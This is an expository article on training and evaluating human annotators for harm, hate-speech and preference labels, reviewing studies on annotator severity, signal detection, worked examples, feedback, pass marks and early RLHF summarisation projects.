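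The median annotator finished in 49 minutes, spending less than two minutes on each comment to answer ten questions plus others about the group targeted. Sachdeva and colleagues excluded people whose infit fell outside 0.37 to 1.9, who worked too fast, who seemed to be outside the United States, or who failed to notice obvious target groups. This left 8,472 annotators, about three quarters of the original number, and 39,565 comments.

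The remaining annotators still differed in severity by much more than chance would explain. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the severity estimates, so 94% of the variance in those estimates reflects real differences between annotators and the rest is error. The real differences were about four times as large as the typical error, enough to sort annotators into five or six distinct levels of severity. The original group probably varied even more, because annotators were also excluded for extreme severity.

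Agreement was still low, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for every question on the original answer scales. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this need not be a problem, because annotators with very different severities should give different answers to the same comment. In their view, each annotator only needs to be consistent. This holds for disagreement caused by severity, but inconsistency and differences in values also lower alpha, and the model does not remove them.

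Part of the low agreement came from the answer scales. For example, people did not use the five options on the genocide question in an orderly way, so the researchers merged them into two. Alpha rose for every question after they simplified the scales. Agreement also depends on the mix of comments. On the reference set, Sachdeva and Boudol report alphas between 0.54 and 0.81.

The dataset also shows why halo is hard to establish. Answers about violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, and answers about insult and respect correlated at 0.89. Some annotators may have let a general dislike of a comment decide all ten answers, but a call for genocide is also a call for violence, so high correlations would appear even without halo.

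#### Annotators' identity and the group targeted

Severity can change with the group that a comment is about. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, giving each annotator two severities. For the median Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white, with the comment's estimated hatefulness held equal. On a yes/no question that the annotator would otherwise flag 50% of the time, this would raise the chance of a flag to 59%. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, almost no difference.

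The group medians are better evidence than the figures for individuals, which are rough. The comparison covers 4,276 annotators but only 27,019 ratings, so on average each person judged at most about five comments targeting Black people and two targeting white people. Most individual differences were not statistically significant.

Liberals were also more inclined than conservatives to find hate in comments that targeted Black people. Income and education made no clear difference. In a wider comparison of eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were each significantly more inclined to find hate in comments targeting their own group. Latinx annotators were not, even though the dataset had plenty of their ratings.

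These results do not show that any group is more severe in general. An annotator whose standard depends on the target differs from others in values or knowledge, and a single severity estimate hides this difference by averaging across targets. Researchers capture it by adding an interaction term to the model, which adjusts an annotator's severity for each target group.

Even with that term, the scale depends on who took part. More than 80% of the annotators identified as white, so the comments' scores mostly reflect white annotators' judgement. If nearly all of them missed the meaning of a coded insult, the model would give the comment a mild score, and the few people who recognised the insult would look severe.

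### Sensitivity and criterion

The Rasch model needs linkage but no expert key. Where a key exists, signal detection theory offers a simpler way to describe an annotator who answers yes or no. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint signals against background noise. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the annotator flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that she flags. From these come

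sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

In signal detection theory, each item gives the annotator an impression of harm, which can be weak or strong. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for harmless items and one for harmful items. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, and an annotator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion is the strength of impression at which she starts to flag items, measured from the point halfway between the two centres. A severe annotator has a negative criterion because she flags items even when her impression of harm is weak.

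The first three annotators below are equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones:

| Annotator | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, half of items harmful | Accuracy, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 81% | 72% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Lenient | 69% | 7% | 2 | +0.5 | 81% | 91% |
| Less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

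When harm is rare, the lenient annotator has the highest accuracy even though she misses almost a third of the harmful items. The severe annotator is only slightly more accurate than the less sensitive one. A project that selects annotators by their accuracy on material with little harm will therefore tend to choose lenient people.

The criterion corresponds roughly to severity in the Rasch model, and sensitivity (d′) corresponds roughly to the discrimination that Mignemi and colleagues add to that model. In their study of identity, Sachdeva and colleagues instead use "sensitivity" to mean an annotator's readiness to find hate in a comment, which is severity as defined here, not d′.

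Mistakes in the key can distort the results of both formulas, since the key determines which flags count as hits. The formulas also fail when an annotator flags all of the harmful items or none of the harmless ones, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the counts.

On the DICES conversations, for example, the crowdworkers' majority verdicts had a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 8% when scored against the experts' key. These rates give a d′ of about 1.15 and a criterion of about 0.83, so the majority was lenient and only moderately sensitive. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, it would have matched the key on about 72% of conversations instead of 66%. Making the crowdworkers more severe would therefore have removed only a small part of the mismatch, most of which comes from a different view of which conversations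 are unsafe.

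## How annotators are trained from worked examples

Training from worked examples is meant to bring annotators' view of what is unsafe closer to the experts'. Annotators study the examples and their rationales, then practise on further items before the real work begins. The full procedure has five parts:

| Part | What the project does | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Experts pick items and label them | The annotator learns where the line between two labels runs |
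| Rationales | Experts write down the reason for each label | She learns which features decide the label, so she can judge texts unlike the examples |
| Practice | She labels new items herself | She gets used to applying the rules |
| Feedback | She sees the correct label and the reason after each answer | She discovers which of her own assumptions are wrong |
| Pass mark | Only people who score well enough on a test may continue | The workforce changes, even if no individual does |

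Annotators can go wrong at different stages of judging, and the remedy depends on the stage. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article on training assessors in the health professions, divides judging into recognising the relevant behaviour, interpreting it against the criteria, and turning that interpretation into a rating. An annotator who overlooks a dangerous sentence in a long response needs practice in reading closely. If she notices the sentence but thinks a polite warning makes up for it, she needs an explanation of the rule.

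Written standards alone may not be enough to train raters. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, researchers gave dog handlers a list of benchmarks for rating search dogs. They concluded that the list was insufficient for at least some handlers, who might have benefited from seeing and discussing examples of each level.

### An invented training item

Suppose that a policy tells annotators to flag any response that helps the user get into someone else's private space without permission. A user writes that her flatmate has started locking her bedroom, and asks how to open the door without a key. The chatbot tells her to respect her flatmate's privacy. It then adds that many bedroom locks have a small hole in the outside handle, and that a straightened paper clip will release them. The training item might look like this:

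| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Harmful |
| Rationale | The user wants to enter a room that another person has locked, and the response explains how. The advice about privacy does not make the instructions any less usable. If the bedroom were the user's own, the same instructions would be acceptable. |
| Feedback after the answer "not harmful" | The correct label is "harmful". The response does start with good advice, but the rule is about what it helps the user to do. Check whose room it is, and whether the response gives a method that could work. |

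From the rationale, the annotator can learn the two facts that decide the case, one that doesn't matter, and what would have to change for the label to change. A rationale such as "This response could cause harm" would only have repeated the label.

An annotator can give the right label for the wrong reason. If she flags an item because she thinks all advice about locks is dangerous, telling her she is correct will strengthen her mistake. The project can catch this by including a second item in which the user is locked out of her own bedroom. It should also avoid a training set in which every difficult item is harmful, since annotators might just learn to flag more.

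### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists developed much the same procedure for managers who assess employees. An older method, rater error training, taught managers about common mistakes such as leniency, severity and halo. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that this training reduces the mistakes but can also make ratings less accurate. One likely reason is that a manager who has learnt to see high scores as a sign of leniency will lower some scores that were deserved.

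In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training to get everyone to judge by the same standard. Participants first used job descriptions to work out what a job required. They then rated a fictitious employee and justified their ratings. Finally, the trainer gave them the correct ratings and the group discussed the differences.

A later version takes about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out a definition of each aspect of performance, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour that would earn a high or a low score. Trainees rate someone in a practice video and compare their ratings on a whiteboard. The trainer then tells them what scores that person should receive and why. These target scores are an expert key, and the explanations are rationales.

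Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. An update by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average trained person is more accurate than about 80% of untrained people by the first estimate, and about 69% by the second.

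The second estimate deserves more weight because it rests on more evidence. The gap between the two may also reflect how the studies measured accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements in differential accuracy, which is roughly how well someone ranks employees on each aspect of performance. A manager who scores everybody one point too low can still do well on this measure.

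Both estimates are for the whole training package, so they don't show which parts work. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts separately against a more carefully designed control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the benefit. Teaching people about the standard itself brought their ratings closer to one another, but the ratings were no more accurate than the control group's.

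Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but annotators can agree with each other while applying a different standard from the experts'. This matters for projects that judge their training by agreement. McCusker and Hauenstein's result suggests that a project with little time should give annotators practice with feedback before it lengthens the instructions. However, the result comes from a single study of workplace ratings, and managers probably start with a better idea of good work than annotators have of an unfamiliar content policy.

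People can also learn the content without applying it. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues taught 68 psychology students in four groups and left another 17 untrained. One group learnt about the aspects of performance and the common standard, another about observing behaviour, a third about typical rating errors, and the fourth about all of these. Before the training, straight afterwards and a month later, every student watched a 30-minute video of an office employee and rated the employee's work.

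Students did better on tests of what they had studied, such as rating errors. But only the group that had covered everything gave ratings of the employee's main tasks that were closer to the experts' than the other groups' were. Ratings of helpful behaviour towards colleagues did not differ by type of training. The study had 15 to 19 students per group, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The combined course may have done better because it contained more teaching. Even so, a quiz about the rules is a poor substitute for a test on real items.

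Accuracy at observing events improved from one session to the next in all groups, including the untrained one. Without the untrained group, the researchers might have credited this improvement to the courses. An annotation project can make this mistake if it tests people before and after training but has no untrained group for comparison.

Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pooled four studies with 471 American students, who rated one strong and one weak candidate in videos of a management exercise. Training helped the students most in identifying weak performance, and its location made little difference. This is mildly encouraging for harm labelling, where the main purpose is to find bad responses. But the videos were chosen to show clear examples of good and bad behaviour, whereas annotators need most help with borderline cases.

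### Choosing the examples

Experts often illustrate a rule with typical cases, which annotators would probably have labelled correctly anyway. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested whether ambiguous cases teach more. Crowdworkers answered questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", where the answer depended on what the researchers wanted. In one task, wolves and foxes counted as dogs but toys and statues did not, because the labels were supposedly for a machine that had to avoid animals.

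The researchers wrote six such tasks for the same 40 images and varied what annotators saw alongside the instructions. Nine annotators judged each image in each version. The table gives the average accuracy across the six tasks, calculated from the published results, and the accuracy on the task with wolves and foxes.

| Shown with the instructions | Average of six tasks | Wolves and foxes count as dogs |
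|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Names of ambiguous concepts | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous images with names | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Ambiguous images worked better than random ones on five of the six tasks. On the wolves-and-foxes task, random examples were slightly worse than none. The names were short descriptions such as "toy dog", sorted into things to select and things to leave out, and they worked better than images alone on every task. A name identifies the category the rule covers, which the annotator would otherwise have to guess from a single picture. This is some evidence for adding rationales to examples, although a two-word name explains much less than a rationale would.

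Annotators also applied what they had learnt to related cases. On the same task, those whose ambiguous examples included a robot dog marked "no" correctly rejected stuffed toys 89% to 100% of the time, although their examples included no stuffed toys. Annotators given random examples did so only 22% of the time. Accuracy was lower on wolves and foxes, at 15% with random examples, 44% with ambiguous images and 74% with names. Some annotators may not have been able to tell a fox from a dog, which a worked example can't easily fix.

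A harm-labelling project would probably see smaller gains than these. Many of the test images belonged to the same categories as the examples, so annotators had in effect seen the answer. A rule about robot dogs is also easy to state, and few people have strong feelings about it. The differences between the last three rows of the table are small enough to be due to chance.

Experts may not know which cases are ambiguous, because the right answer seems obvious to them. Pradhan and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to search the internet for images that the labeling instructions did not clearly cover. Workers who could see earlier workers' finds submitted a valid ambiguous image 93% of the time, compared with 60% for those who worked alone. Fewer images were useful, five of 15 in the first group and four of 15 in the second. A reward-model project could ask annotators to write prompts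 and responses that its instructions do not clearly cover, and have experts label the best ones.

Even well-chosen examples cover only some of the cases annotators will meet. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) gave annotators different examples for each item. The task was to highlight the participants, treatments and outcomes in sentences from medical trial reports. For each new sentence, a program searched 1,636 expert-labelled sentences and displayed the three most similar in meaning. For instance, a sentence reporting that side effects did not differ between two groups came with one reporting no serious side effects.

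Annotators with these examples reached an average kappa of 0.68 with the expert key, compared with 0.40 for annotators who had only general instructions and a few fixed examples. The improvement remained when the researchers took a majority vote of three annotators:

| Part of the sentence | Fixed examples | Examples for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Treatments | 0.46 | 0.76 |
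| Outcomes | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Collecting more votes per sentence did not make up for using fixed examples. On outcomes, the kappa of annotators with fixed examples fell from 0.35 with three votes to 0.31 with all available votes (about 11 per sentence on average), as one would expect if many of them misunderstood the task in the same way. Giving more weight to reliable annotators worked better. With all the votes, this method raised the group's kappa on participants to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for three annotators with matched examples. Matched examples still produced higher kappa on treatments and outcomes.

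Zlabinger and colleagues did not randomly assign annotators to the two groups. They took the fixed-example group's labels from an earlier study, which had 403 annotators and a different interface, while their own group had 26 annotators. Some of the gap may therefore come from who took part. For about 73% of sentences, annotators said that at least one example had been useful, and they labelled those sentences more accurately. But common types of sentence are easier to label and easier to match to examples, so the examples may not have caused the higher accuracy.

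Showing examples during the work also differs from training, because annotators may depend on them without learning the rule. This is a particular risk for harm labels. A search for similar texts might match the request about the flatmate's bedroom with one from a user locked out of her own. The two requests would have nearly the same wording but need opposite labels, and an annotator in a hurry might copy the example's label. Showing the rationale with each example would make the difference easier to notice.

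### Feedback and pass marks

In *Scaling Semantic Frame Annotation*, Chang, Paritosh and colleagues (2015) tested immediate feedback on a task in which annotators decided what a word meant in a given sentence. "Century", for example, can mean a length of time or a particular period in the calendar. For each meaning, the screen showed several sentences that experts had already sorted.

The experiment covered 32 words in 881 sentences, and at least seven annotators worked on each word. For 16 of the words, a smiling or frowning face appeared after each choice to show whether it matched the expert key. Annotators received no feedback on the other 16. Half of the annotators began with the feedback words and half with the others, so that general practice would not favour either set.

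Annotators could change their answer after seeing a frowning face, so someone could get everything right by clicking until the face smiled. The researchers therefore recorded first choices separately from final ones, since only first choices can show that an annotator has learnt something. The design may still understate the value of feedback, because annotators who started with feedback could have applied what they learnt to the words they later labelled without it.

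Chang and colleagues conclude that non-experts can learn to do the task accurately. Their annotators could also dispute a frown, and some of their objections exposed real mistakes in the answer key. Without that option, the feedback would have trained annotators to repeat mistakes in the key that they had already noticed. However, a frown doesn't show why an answer was wrong, so an annotator who got the flatmate item wrong would have to guess whether the problem was the paper clip, the locked room or the chatbot's tone.

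Many projects follow the practice questions with a pass mark. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) adopted one after simpler methods failed. Its annotators judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official guidelines for this are not obvious. A national official counts as living in her country, but a city official does not count as living in her city. In early trials, annotators read the instructions and tried one sample problem, and many still misunderstood the rules. Selecting people by their score on questions with known answers didn't solve this, because they learned nothing from the questions.

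The researchers then built a short course in which each new rule came with a question, and annotators received feedback as soon as they answered. A six-question quiz followed. Anyone who failed could repeat the training once, with the quiz questions in a different order, and those who failed again had to leave. People who passed earned a one-dollar bonus.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants are right 85% of the time and the other 40 are right 65% of the time. Their average accuracy is 77%. If the quiz removes all of the weaker group, the average rises to 85% although nobody has improved. To measure what applicants learn from a course, a project would have to assign them to it at random, test everyone on new items, and include the scores of those who fail. If applicants retake the same quiz, they may pass only because they remember the answers.

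Chen and colleagues did not test the course in this way, because everyone in the main experiment took it. Their best-known result, a rise in accuracy of 16.7 percentage points, came later, when trained annotators who disagreed about a sentence debated it in a live chat. In the transcripts, 18% of changed answers came from learning something about the rules, so some people who had passed the quiz had evidently not understood everything in it.

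### Reading a rationale and writing one

On the flatmate item, the annotator reads an expert's rationale, which gives her information she may lack. Other projects have annotators write rationales for their own labels. This gives an annotator no new information, but it may make her check her answer, and it shows the project team how she reached it.

Citing work on annotators' rationales by Kutlu and others (2020), Pradhan and colleagues hoped for both benefits when they asked workers to name the ambiguity in each image they found. The names revealed misunderstandings, including some of the researchers' own. One worker submitted a photograph of a Chihuahua with the name "toy dog", which looked like a mistake until the researchers learnt that the term refers to small breeds. They also mistook a picture of a man for spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

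The evidence that writing reasons makes labels more accurate is weaker. According to Pradhan and colleagues, the image-labelling study *Revolt* (2017) found that asking annotators for justifications without using them further did not raise accuracy. *Microtalk* (2016), by Drapeau and others, included a second step in which annotators read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and could change their own answer. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on extra labels improved it more.

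When Chen and colleagues repeated the *Microtalk* procedure, accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points, less than half the gain from live debate. Debate was slower, averaging 225 seconds per discussion, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering. Together, these studies suggest that annotators benefit more from seeing someone else's reasons than from writing down their own. But the arguments came from other annotators, so a persuasive one could also lead people to the wrong answer. An expert's rationale is less likely to mislead them if the answer key is correct.

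Free-text reasons are also slow to check. Pradhan and colleagues mention an early project in which compulsory written feedback produced so much unhelpful text that the researchers made it optional. The course in *Cicero* avoided this problem by having annotators pick the best justification from a list. The wrong options left out the rule, misapplied it or made assumptions that the sentence did not support, and the course's feedback explained what was wrong with them.

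The same exercise would suit the flatmate item. One wrong option might be that the response is harmful because the user plans to steal something, though she never says so. Another might be that information about opening locks is always harmful, which is not in the policy. An annotator who chose either reason would still have given the correct label, and only that choice would show that she needed more training.

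## How close trained annotators come to expert labels

The most direct test of practice with rationales used uncivil posts, which are similar to harmful ones. In *Better Crowdcoding*, Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021) asked people to sort social media posts and news comments into civil and uncivil. A post was uncivil if it was needlessly disrespectful, for instance through name-calling, vulgarity or an accusation of lying, or if it tried to stop other people from speaking. Most harm policies are narrower, but they have the same problem that annotators start with their own ideas of what the label means.

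### Seven practice posts and a codebook

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. All participants labelled the same 30 posts, with a brief description of each label on the screen. The control group had only those descriptions. The codebook group also read a 572-word guide with definitions, examples and common mistakes, and kept a summary of it in view. The training group practised on seven posts. After each answer they learned whether it was correct and read a detailed justification of the correct label. The last group had both the codebook and the practice.

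The answer key came from four undergraduates led by one of the researchers. They had trained on the same codebook, labelled the posts independently with an alpha of 0.77, and debated every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with people who had trained for much longer but were not otherwise experts. Posts the four had disagreed on were somewhat more likely to be labelled uncivil in the end, often because one of them had recognised a slur or a political falsehood that the others missed. The researchers then picked 15 civil and 15 uncivil posts that varied in how hard it had been to agree on a label.

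The experiment ran once with 217 students at Ohio State University and once with 677 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. These are the crowdworkers' results, with the accuracy of the two middle groups worked out from the published odds ratios:

| Group | Estimated accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 67% | 0.36 |
| Codebook | 71% | 0.38 |
| Practice | 73% | 0.38 |
| Codebook and practice | 73% | 0.38 |

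On a 30-post test, the difference between 67% and 73% is about two correct answers. Training removed fewer than a fifth of the disagreements with the key.

Crowdworkers who had only the codebook did slightly better than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which states that training improves quality but codebooks do not. The abstract's conclusion matches the students' results better. It also holds for people who had already practised, since the codebook added almost nothing for them.

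Alpha barely moved because accuracy on a difficult post can rise while agreement falls. Suppose training raises the share of annotators who label a post correctly from 30% to 45%. The chance that two annotators match then falls from 58% to about 51%, because fewer of them make the same mistake. Judging the training by agreement would have missed most of the improvement in this experiment.

Students showed no significant overall gain from any kind of instruction. Their groups were about a third the size of the crowdworkers' groups, and Budak and colleagues describe the estimates as very noisy, so the study could have missed a gain of a few points.

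Projects often collect several labels for each item and take the majority, so the researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing small groups from their participants. With three trained crowdworkers per post, the majority matched the key 77% of the time. If each worker were right 73% of the time on every post and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 82% of the time. The shortfall suggests that trained workers still tended to miss the same posts.

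Untrained crowdworkers gained even less from voting. Their accuracy peaked at five votes and then fell, and the largest groups were no more accurate than one person. Neither they nor the workers given only a codebook reached 75% accuracy at any group size. Similarly, in *DEXA*, extra votes did not make up for poor examples.

Practice takes the same amount of time whether an annotator goes on to label one post or a thousand. In the simulation with three workers per post, labelling all 30 posts took workers about two and a half hours in total with practice alone and four hours with practice and the codebook. If a few workers did most of the labelling, as usually happens on Mechanical Turk, the total for practice alone fell to an hour and forty minutes.

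### A greater readiness to call posts uncivil

Instruction also made people more likely to call a post uncivil, whether or not it was. In both experiments, practice raised accuracy on uncivil posts, while every kind of instruction lowered it on civil ones. Among students, practice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.33 for uncivil posts and by 0.63 for civil ones. A student who would correctly label 60% of uncivil posts and 80% of civil ones without practice would correctly label about 67% and 72% with it. The two changes nearly cancel out, which fits the lack of an overall gain.

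The choice of practice posts is an obvious possible explanation, since five of the seven were uncivil. Annotators who have just seen "uncivil" be the right answer five times may come to expect it. Budak and colleagues did not test this explanation. They used a single set of practice posts and acknowledge that a different mix might have changed the result.

The mix of practice posts can't be the whole explanation, because participants who had only the codebook shifted in the same direction. The codebook lists the features that make a post uncivil, and people who know what to look for will find more incivility. Some of the shift may have been a correction, if untrained participants were overlooking slurs and threats labeled uncivil in the key. A researcher could test how much the mix matters by randomly assigning annotators to see two, four or five uncivil posts out of seven and comparing how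 often they later flag civil ones.

The shift matters for harm labels. Suppose, for example, that an annotator flags 60% of harmful responses and 20% of harmless ones before training, and 75% of harmful responses and 32% of harmless ones afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 60% | 75% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 20% | 32% |
| Accuracy when half of the responses are harmful | 70% | 71.5% |
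| Accuracy when 10% are harmful | 78% | 68.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.10 |

After training, the annotator is hardly any better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones, but she has gone from somewhat lenient to slightly severe. On a test where half the responses are harmful, her accuracy improves slightly. But in a batch of 1,000 responses of which 100 are harmful, she now catches 75 of the harmful ones instead of 60 and wrongly flags 288 harmless ones instead of 180. At these rates, training raises her accuracy only if more than about 44% of the responses are harmful.

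She catches 15 more harmful responses but raises 108 more false alarms, so the extra flags are still worth having if missing a harmful response is more than about seven times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A project can judge this only if it scores annotators separately on harmful and harmless items.

Even the crowdworkers' six-point gain could, in principle, have come from a shift in criterion. An annotator with a d′ of 1.23 who flags 41% of uncivil posts and 7% of civil ones has an accuracy of 67% on a balanced test. If she moves to a neutral criterion with the same sensitivity, her accuracy rises to 73%. These starting rates are extreme, but the majority of the DICES crowdworkers had similar ones, flagging 40% of unsafe conversations and 8% of safe ones. The overall gain alone is therefore weak evidence that practice made the crowdworkers better at telling uncivil posts from civil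 ones.

### Gains from screening and training together

Budak and colleagues let everyone who finished the practice go on to the main task, no matter how badly they did. This makes their result easier to interpret than most. But 106 of the 783 crowdworkers who agreed to take part did not finish, and careless people may have been more likely to give up when the instructions were long.

A larger experiment did use a pass mark. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, collected 68,000 labels from Mechanical Turk workers under 34 combinations of task, screening, training and payment. In each combination, 40 workers each labelled 50 items. The four tasks, each with five possible answers, were estimating how many people were in a photograph, rating the sentiment of a tweet, finding the word that did not belong in a list,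 and judging the credibility of a tweet.

On the first three tasks, the researchers compared an open control group with workers selected in four ways. Some needed a minimum amount of experience and a good approval record on the platform. Others had to answer at least four out of five questions correctly on a reading test. A third set trained on examples and descriptions of how to apply the labels, then had to get eight out of ten practice items right. A fourth set had to pass both tests. Half of the groups could also earn a bonus for matching the most common answer.

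Screening and training both improved the labels, and the bonus made little difference to workers who had passed a test. The improvement held whether the researchers compared workers with the majority or with "expert" labels, but the source of the "expert" labels differed by task. For the photographs, the researchers set the answers themselves when they selected the images. For the word lists, a computer program inserted the word that didn't belong. For sentiment, the closest of the three tasks to judging harm, the labels came from an existing dataset of human ratings, which one of the researchers checked after converting it to a shorter scale.

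The differences were also smaller than the significance tests suggest. Cramér's V measures association on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Calculated from the published results for the three tasks together, it is 0.08 between a worker's condition and matching the majority, and 0.05 between condition and matching the experts. The tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat a worker's 50 answers as independent, when someone who misunderstands the task will get many of them wrong for the same reason.

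The pass mark, like the quiz in *Cicero*, also makes it hard to separate learning from selection. If half of the applicants were right 85% of the time and the other half 65%, those who got at least eight items out of ten right would average about 80%, compared with 75% for all applicants, even if the examples had taught them nothing. Mitra and colleagues show that a project can get better labels this way, which may be enough for its purposes, but they do not show that the workers learned anything.

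The credibility task was the hardest, and its answer key came from three university librarians. The researchers found no significant differences in how closely the groups matched these experts. Every group had passed both the reading test and the training test, and the groups differed only in how the researchers paid them or combined their answers, so the comparison doesn't test whether training helps with difficult judgements. The crowd's answers correlated with the librarians' at roughly 0.40 to 0.45, so even screened and trained workers judged credibility quite differently from the experts.

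### A definition without practice

Many projects give annotators a definition but no practice. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested the effect of a definition alone, using 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. They randomly assigned 56 people to one of two surveys. One displayed Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, and the other contained no definition.

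| Average answer | With definition | Without definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets that should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The only statistically significant difference was in how often people favored a ban. People who had read the definition gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. People who hadn't read it called many tweets hateful but would not have banned them. The definition seems to have persuaded readers that tweets that broke the rule should be banned, without changing how offensive they found the tweets.

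Seeing the definition did not bring annotators closer together. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, with no consistent advantage for those who saw it. Six researchers familiar with several definitions of hate speech had reached only 0.38 on the larger collection from which the tweets came. The study had no expert labels to compare against, so it measured agreement rather than accuracy, and 56 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. But Röttger and colleagues also found that their short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions. Twitter's rule banned direct attacks on people because of their ethnicity or religion, but readers still had to decide whether a sneer about refugees' morals was a direct attack.

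Annotators with low agreement can still come close to an expert's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the votes that several annotators had already cast on each. The expert matched the majority on 88.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.73, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators had been unanimous.

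Individual annotators agreed with one another much less, with an average kappa of 0.47. The expert's average kappa with each of them was 0.65. This would be expected if the annotators shared the expert's standard but made scattered mistakes in applying it, because a vote cancels such mistakes. The DICES crowdworkers had a different standard from the experts, so even a large group's vote often differed from the expert labels. Knowing which of these situations applies can help a project decide whether to spend its money on more votes or on better training. The TikTok study's figures are approximate because it used only one expert and a small sample, and it did not compare trained with untrained annotators.

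### Preference labels in the early projects

Most of the evidence on preference labels comes from developers who described how they chose and trained annotators, then reported how often people agreed. The early projects were fairly open about this, and their methods varied widely.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used worked examples from the start. For one set of tasks, annotators picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four story continuations. They learned from written instructions and about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. The researchers noted that the instructions alone did not completely define the task.

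Their summarisation task went less well. The model trained on the annotators' choices learned to copy, taking 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries straight from the source text. The annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit.

The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, and copied sentences tend to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues counted 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries as accurate. They concluded that the annotators had been judging a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn, and suspected that some mainly checked whether a summary matched the text because this was quick. A worked example in which an accurate but copied summary is ranked below a good paraphrase, with the reason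 written beside it, would have addressed this gap, but the researchers would have had to foresee the problem to write one.

The next project gave annotators much more training. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators before writing instructions for the rest. New annotators then completed paid practice on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay.

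Training continued during the work. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the annotators involved. They also ran a chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed difficult cases by video, and dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

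On summaries from one model, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). By this measure, the annotators probably had little room left to improve, because the researchers' own labels were no more consistent. The higher figure doesn't show that the annotators were better judges than the researchers who trained them, since the margins of error overlap and annotators who have learned the researchers' preferences may reproduce them quite consistently.

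Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from roughly 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. On the comparisons where the researchers could check, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The researchers still collected only one label for most pairs because they preferred to have more pairs.

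Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase must have come from people giving way, but it also suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one person had missed a detail. An answer key made by discussion might have shown differences between annotators that a single researcher's first impression could not.

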